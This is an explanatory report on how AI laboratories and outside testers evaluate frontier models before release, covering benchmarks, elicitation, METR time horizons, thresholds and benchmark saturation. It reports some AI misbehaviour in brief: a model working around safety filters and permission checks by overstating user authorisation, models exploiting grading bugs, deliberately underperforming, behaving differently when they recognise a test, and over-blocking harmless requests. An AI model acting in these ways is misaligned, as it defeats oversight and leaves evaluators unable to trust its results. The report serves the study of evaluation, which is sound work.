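# Whether AI capabilities can outpace the tests used to judge them, and what that means for releasing models

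## What do laboratories test before releasing a model?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test each new one before release, partly to find out whether it could help someone cause a disaster. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that the company's assessments of such abilities rely increasingly on subjective judgment. Whether capabilities can outpace the tests, and what a laboratory should then do about release, depends first on what the tests are and what laboratories conclude from them.

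An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Laboratories publish many of the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They use the results to make decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on which findings require which precautions.

### Kinds of evaluation

The quickest evaluation to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier models since 2023. It keeps two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. Models passed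 the experts' biology score at the start of 2024. However, a high score on these questions doesn't show that a model can help someone carry out laboratory work, such as growing a virus.

Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester gives the model a goal and some tools, and the model must complete many steps without help. In one of UK AISI's tasks, it must design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, by finding the right sequences in online databases and assembling them into a correct file. Models in 2025 could find the sequences from quite vague instructions but often failed to join them in the right order, a weakness that a question set would not have exposed.

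In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Anthropic, for instance, had two experts in chemical weapons defence work with Mythos Preview. Much like Anthropic's biology testers, they found the model very good at pulling together published knowledge but weak where the work called for a new approach. The quality of such findings depends heavily on who the experts are and how long they spend with the model.

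An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. UK AISI had non-experts write a protocol, a step-by-step laboratory procedure, for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an invented number, their odds would have been 0.25 (20% divided by 80%), and 4.7 times those odds corresponds to a success rate of about 54%. The effect is large, but it applies to writing a procedure, not to carrying one out.

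Behavioural tests examine how a model acts in a staged situation. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which testers told the model to assert claims that it could otherwise identify as false. Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models, mostly when the falsehood looked harmless.

### Ability and tendency

Evaluators distinguish between a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Which of these matters depends on the danger. If a terrorist wants help with a weapon, the terrorist supplies the intent, so the model's ability is the main thing to measure. If the worry is that a model will sabotage its own developer, both matter. Among the evidence a developer might offer against this risk, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists tests showing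 that its models could not carry out sabotage unnoticed and evidence that they have no propensity to try.

To measure a capability, testers try to find the best performance a model can reach. They remove the model's refusals, give it tools, rewrite prompts that led to failures, and report the best score from several versions. This process, called elicitation, can change the results substantially. UK AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside software built around a model raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with only a minimal set-up. A tester who skipped that step would have underestimated what a determined user could achieve. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2024 entry in its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step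 by step or taking the best of several attempts.

A propensity test, by contrast, examines how a model ordinarily behaves, so testers leave its usual training unchanged and vary the situation.

### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a laboratory's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out four thresholds and the precautions the company plans for each. It took effect in July 2026 and was still current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories" of severe risk, including biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was revising the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability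 Levels.

What the tests have to show depends on how a threshold is worded. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and until May 2026 it covered models that could "significantly" help teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded in April that on a very literal reading many models already did that, because they made people more productive. The current wording is much narrower and requires the model to replace scarce human expertise, so that a team with, for example, millions of dollars could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

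Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve that.

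Laboratories cannot test directly for most of these dangers, since no one will build a weapon to see whether a model helps. Every evaluation in this area tests a substitute, and people have to supply the argument connecting the results to the real danger.

### From training to release

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are a single model with two sets of safeguards, went through a fairly typical sequence of tests. Anthropic published their system card on September 1, 2026.

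Anthropic took snapshots of the model at various points during training and also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Its reviewers searched the training data for signs that the model was cheating on its exercises or reasoning about how a grader would score it.

Laboratories usually deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff and systems, well before public release. Internal deployment carries its own risks because the model now interacts with the company's infrastructure, and Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. Internal deployment also provides evidence about how a model behaves. With Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that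 Anthropic monitored. Staged tests can easily miss behaviour that rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run of 3,000 test conversations would show no instance about 74% of the time.

Anthropic tested the model's capabilities on Mythos 5.1 or the helpful-only version, because Fable 5.1's blocks would have hidden some of them. Trials with people are slow, so for Mythos Preview the company had run them on an earlier snapshot and used automated scores to check that the snapshot was comparable to the finished model.

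Anthropic then compared the results with its thresholds. It judged that the new model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but also, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of replacing rare experts. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive. The test seemed saturated, with scores too near the maximum to be informative, and its targets were simulated people.

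Laboratories also test the safeguards that a model over a threshold needs. The main safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. For Fable 5.1, testers inside and outside Anthropic looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around the safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of one of critical severity. The classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity requests, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for a wider safety margin.

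Outside testers contribute at several of these stages. Two of the main ones are government bodies, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI, which tests advanced AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, concentrates on how far models can work on their own, including on AI research itself. Its findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of dramatically speeding up AI research. METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, and found it substantially better at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was unsure. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of these findings before METR signed off on it, which may limit the summary's independence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went further in November 2026, when its *Our first phase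 of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a laboratory.

At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's published risk assessment. In September, this process led Anthropic to release Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar progression, from containment during research, to behaviour testing and close monitoring during internal use, to protection against misuse at scale.

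### Two arguments for release

Under a safety framework, a laboratory can defend a release by arguing either that the model can't do the harm in question or that, even if it can, the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI relied on safeguards in September 2026 for its model Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The argument from inability relies on a rule-out test, which a model must fail for the laboratory to conclude that it is below a threshold. The test is a task that any model capable of the harm would be able to do, set under the most favourable conditions the laboratory can arrange. If the model fails, it lacks something that the harm requires. This conclusion holds only if the task really is necessary for the harm and the failure was not due to poor elicitation. A pass proves much less. Writing a sound protocol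 removes one reason to think that a model couldn't guide a novice through months of failed experiments, but does not show that the model could.

Laboratories have several ways of building such an argument. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes them. A relative assessment takes the least effort. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the laboratory already considers safe, the laboratory can judge the new model safe too. That usually suffices for models behind the frontier. The strongest model yet built has no stronger predecessor to be compared with, but a laboratory can still argue that it is about as capable as a model already on the market with safeguards, and give it the same safeguards.

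A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply a skill that attackers lack. Experts might say, for example, that novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack hands-on laboratory technique. Testers then check whether the model can get novices through laboratory procedures. If it can't, the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. The weakness of this method is that it relies on the experts to choose the right bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids that by having people act out a substantial part of the attack, with and without the model, and measuring how much their success rate changes.

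The Frontier Model Forum stresses that developers may run these methods in parallel or in another order. But laboratories generally turn to the slower, more expensive methods because a model has done too well on the cheap ones. As models become more capable, it gets harder to show that they can't do something.

A laboratory that relies on safeguards to justify a release doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model is. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold for known weapons, and applied strong classifiers anyway. Where it already has the necessary protections in place, the company may examine the threshold question in less detail. But safeguards are imperfect too, and they are hard to test because attackers adapt. By late 2025, UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Good safeguards can still make jailbreaking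 harder. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

Laboratories need capability tests even when they have safeguards, because how strong a safeguard must be depends on whom it has to stop. For known weapons, Anthropic has individuals and fairly small teams in mind. For new weapons and automated research, it recommends protection against well-resourced attackers, including those who might steal the model. A laboratory that no longer knows what its model can do will struggle to tell which standard applies.

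### The expectation of early warning

In 2023 and 2024, the hope was that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, depended on this. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy matched levels of capability to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Such a pause is only useful if the warning comes early, so the company tested every three months and wanted a sixfold "scaling buffer", roughly meaning that if a model passed the tests, one six times larger in scale should still be below the threshold.

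In October 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish a safety buffer, and that its techniques could not give the confident predictions a buffer requires. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show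 that a model has crossed a threshold.

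## How can a model exceed what a test measures?

A test can mislead a laboratory about a dangerous ability because it has a ceiling: once a model solves nearly every task, its score can't rise much further, however capable it is. A test can also under-elicit, meaning that poor prompts, missing tools or too little effort hide an ability the model has. Or the test may no longer represent the danger its designers had in mind, so that even an accurate score doesn't measure what the laboratory needs to know. Harder tasks fix only the ceiling. Under-elicitation calls for more work on the existing tasks.

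### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon is a well-documented example of a measure that reached its ceiling. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The people are contractors with about five years' experience on average and no prior knowledge of the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; models usually finish several times faster.

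To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's record of passes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where METR estimates h and β separately for each model. Task length enters only through log h minus log t. When t equals h, that difference is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, for example, works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, 80% on one of about 1.2 hours and 37% on one of 30 hours.

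METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Failures on long tasks keep h down. If a model solved every task, raising h would always fit the results slightly better, so the calculation would have no finite answer. If a model solves almost every task, h is finite but largely an extrapolation, because it depends on a few remaining failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

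### Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the scale

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. By February, METR (2026) called even this suite "nearly saturated". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved over 80% of the tasks, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, though another published figure puts the upper bound at 60. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so either upper bound is at least twice the length of any task METR had given the model.

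The curve shows why the interval is so wide. With β still at 0.6, a model whose true horizon is 12 hours should succeed on 37% of 30-hour tasks, while one whose horizon is 60 hours should succeed on 60%. On ten such tasks, that is roughly four successes against six, a difference that chance could easily produce. Repeating each task helps less than it might seem to. METR found that on tasks close to the roughly two-hour horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent only on the rest. The estimated horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

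In a March analysis, METR (2026) tested how other reasonable choices would change its estimates. Leaving out the small share of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also altered the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which keeps it higher on hard tasks, so removing those failures made the curve steeper and lowered the estimate. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, as one would expect of a better model.

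The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that when a researcher had to guess how long a task would take, 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length someone overestimated, which would inflate the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

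ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time, meaning how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more certain than the horizon of any one model. This helps forecasters but is less useful for a release decision, which depends on what a particular model can do. Suppose a laboratory's policy called for stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours (an invented figure). The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would be well below that threshold, but its uncertainty interval would extend past it, so the test could not rule out that the model had reached 40 hours. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6 had to draw on other evidence.

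Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a fairly small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon sharply.

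### The revised suite

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published a revised suite on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

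The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week on the new suite. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Cotra says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January, she put only about a 20% chance on the best horizon exceeding 40 hours by the end of 2026. The working-week figure, from November, is at about that level, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

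Longer tasks have raised the level of ability the test can measure, and METR has also added more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So METR can still find work that the best models do badly, but a computer can't mark most of it, and the time-horizon method relied on automatically scored tasks.

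### Why a pass and a failure are unequal evidence

Under-elicitation is harder to detect than a ceiling, which shows up as scores near the maximum. An under-elicited model gets a low score, which looks just like a real lack of ability.

In an early paper on the problem, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. If a model finds and exploits a security flaw, it has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Testers have no established method for confirming that they have reached a model's best performance.

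The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 at first greatly understated what OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could do. In the benchmark's original form, the model exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. When Project Naptime put different software around the same model, the success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

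A pass also needs checking, because models sometimes get credit without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring. METR therefore has people review suspicious successes. Once a tester has ruled out undeserved credit, a pass shows that the model can do that task.

A failure is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tester would have been more likely to bring out that ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If testing would uncover a real ability 90% of the time, a failure reduces the probability that the model has it to about 9%. If testing would uncover it half the time, a failure reduces the probability only to about 33%. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure never proves inability, but their claim is too strong, because a failure after a long and competent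 effort can be quite good evidence of it.

To judge the risk of misuse, testers don't have to find everything a model could do. They only have to be better at drawing out its abilities than the people who might misuse it, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. If someone steals the model, the thief has the same advantages, so testers can no longer count on being better than attackers. Being better than attackers also isn't enough when the worry is that the model itself will cause harm, because a model acting on its own might use abilities that the testers never found.

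Evaluators have addressed part of the criticism since 2024. METR, for instance, now runs a new model on a small development set of tasks first, where its staff choose the surrounding software and fix spurious failures, and then on a separate test set. They also check whether the model ran out of its computing allowance. These steps make a failure more informative, but testers still cannot rule out that the model would have done better with the best possible set-up.

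Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might need less elaborate software around them, which would make elicitation easier. Evidence from November 2026 is mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on groups of closely related easy questions at different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic groups at high effort, but on only 55.1% at low effort. Across all types of question, GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 percentage points when run at low effort, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost at least 18, so a tester could not have predicted the newer model's loss from the older one's.

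In the same experiments, the models' chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts was close to 100% at either effort setting. Low effort made them less consistent, but repeated attempts would have revealed almost any ability it hid. A tester looking for a dangerous ability should therefore vary the number of attempts as well as the prompts and tools.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which is a harder problem because the model is then working against the tester. As models improve, they pass more tests completely, so the debate about how to interpret failures applies to fewer tests.

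### What a clean record allows

When testers measure how often a model does something harmful, failures are scarce for a different reason. The behaviour may be so rare that testers never see it. If they see no failures, they can put an upper limit on how common the behaviour could be, but that limit is higher than many people would expect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases. The probability of seeing no misbehavior in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials with no misbehavior, the bound is 0.1%. If people used the model ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 cases of misbehavior a day.

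The true number could be far smaller, or zero, because the 10,000 is the most that is compatible with the tests at that level of confidence. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials, so a laboratory would need 30 million clean trials to bring it down to one case a day at that level of use. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from a perfect score. Several models in Kelly and colleagues' study could solve at least one question in each of the 136 groups, but the 95% confidence interval for that 100% result still goes down to 97.3%.

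The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. The first assumption is easy to violate. A laboratory that runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 trials, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the effective number is closer to 30 and the bound is closer to 10%.

One group of questions about spatial relationships in *Humanity's First Exam* shows how badly a sample can mislead. All four versions called for the same reasoning, but on one of them, 15 of the 18 models failed and 78 of the 108 attempts were wrong. The other three versions had 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. A tester who had used only those three would have estimated the failure rate at about 3%, when on the missing version it was 72%. The tester could not have predicted this from the wording of the questions, and more attempts at the same three versions would not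 have revealed it.

Ordinary users will come across such cases only by chance, but attackers will search for them and reuse any they find, so the average rate is the wrong quantity to measure for misuse. The assumption that tests resemble real use also fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it. More trials of the same kind would then make the laboratory more confident without showing how the model behaves outside the test.

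### When a test stops standing for the danger

A test is only a proxy for the danger it is meant to assess, so a laboratory could avoid both a ceiling and under-elicitation and still draw the wrong conclusion. The quality of that proxy can also change as models improve.

Biology questions are a simple example. When models knew little biology, a low score was evidence that they could not help much with a biological weapon. After models overtook the experts on UK AISI's questions, the questions probably still measured knowledge fairly well, but a lack of knowledge was no longer the obstacle that mattered.

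Training can also weaken the connection between a model's test score and its wider abilities. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the time horizon, pointed out that only a handful of long tasks determined the result for earlier models. A developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks, but the higher number would then be a poorer guide to what the model could do elsewhere. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models heavily on programming, where a computer can check the answers, and programming tasks are convenient for tests for the same reason.

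METR warns against overinterpreting the time horizon. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite criterion for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and background knowledge. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when a program checked it. It compares a model with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or outside contractor working for eight hours, not to an experienced employee who knows the project.

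Two findings from late 2026 suggest that the gap is large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work, including the top two models on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those projections come from converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, so the conversion may account for some of the difference.

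Here the tests made models look more capable than they were at ordinary work. How reassuring that is depends on the danger. To replace a laboratory's researchers, a model has to choose good questions and notice when a project is going wrong, so poor judgment is an obstacle to fully automated AI research. Poor judgment hinders hacking much less, because the attacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, and models do best on tasks whose results can be checked.

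A test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Barnett and Thiergart noted that real settings may allow approaches that the testers never thought of, and that a model trained on unusual data, such as genomes, might notice biological threats that people have missed. A test built around one route to a weapon gives no information about other routes. A laboratory can't find these omissions by studying the scores, because the error is in its assumptions about how a model could cause harm.

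### A perfect score without mastery

A model can saturate a test without having mastered the subject. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to show how much the two can differ. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variations that need the same skill. Four people attempted each original question, and the researchers kept only the groups where at least three of them got it right.

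The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its 97.8% single-try accuracy would have given a score of about 70% (0.978 to the power of 16). It scored much higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model nearly always got wrong, and half came from answers that varied between runs.

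These figures probably understate how reliable the models are in general, because the researchers deliberately included only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed at least once. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about what was in an image, and extra reasoning helped little with those. Individual human participants got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' score on a single try. Each person answered only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

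Whether inconsistency limits the harm a model can do depends on how much a mistake sets the user back. Someone who can easily test each attempt needs only one success, and most of the models could solve at least one question in every group. But a person growing a virus may lose weeks to each error, and a model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time would complete all 20 without a mistake only 12% of the time.

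The results also bear on how laboratories choose a rule-out test. A model's failure at a task people find easy, such as counting coffee mugs, is very weak evidence that it would fail at a harder one, such as planning an attack. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person had missed. People and models also tended to do well on opposite types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the models' weakest areas.

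## Can new tests be built as fast as models improve?

When models outgrow a test, the obvious remedy is to build a harder one, as METR did twice in 2026. Rule-out tests only work while models can still fail them, so their continued usefulness depends on whether testers can keep building harder ones.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. It gives three reasons. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Second, benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in use. For example, when researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models became 10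 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Third, people use models in so many ways that testers can't anticipate every failure.

All three problems would remain even if models stopped improving. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, which builds and runs evaluations, argued that as models improve, the need for tests that can support rigorous safety claims could grow faster than the supply. A more capable model can do more things, so testers have more to cover, and each thing is harder to test. Testers could use a list of questions for a chatbot, but an agent needs a working environment and tasks with many steps. Apollo thought that existing tests gave only a spot check of each danger. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, also judged that capability evaluations were not on track for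 the role people expected them to play.

The boldest version of the claim is that, if progress continues at its present rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. This leaves open what trials with people or other methods could show. A benchmark can also remain useful for ranking models long after it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. If a model carries out 40% of the attacks in a hacking test, a better model can still score much higher, but the tester already knows that the first one can hack.

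For some dangers, tests have already fallen behind models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### How long benchmarks last

Phan and colleagues introduced a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), when the best model scored 8%. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 56.8% unaided and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools, according to a summary page also called *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools. Tools added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score, so most of the rise since 2025 probably comes from better models.

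Researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI series tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. By December 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

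The third version, released in March 2026, puts the model in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%.

| Benchmark | Early best score | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Fable 5.2) | 22 months |
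| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (Astra) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (Astra) | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | no comparable early score | 100% (Astra) | |

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the software around the model. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that, with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the standard set-up.

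Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% on an adapted set-up and 49.8% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted score matters more for judging danger because OpenAI's customers can switch on the same settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% without it, and the adapted run cost less ($19,000 compared with $26,000). Judged by the adapted score, ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

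Less capable systems soon reach similar scores. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open model without internet access on four modest graphics processors and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Faisal mentions a tiny model, with only 76 million parameters, that scored 35.69% there. This is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, although on a different set of puzzles, and few people would call the two models equally capable. Once developers know what a test looks like, they can build systems specifically for it, and the score is then a weaker measure of general ability.

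These benchmarks are famous partly because they were so hard and fell so fast, so they may not be typical. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them in regular use by the large developers. They called a benchmark saturated when its five best models were too close together for the test to distinguish them reliably. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, their index is

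S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. When the scores are identical, R is zero and S is 1. S falls towards zero as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, and 14 scored at least 0.9.

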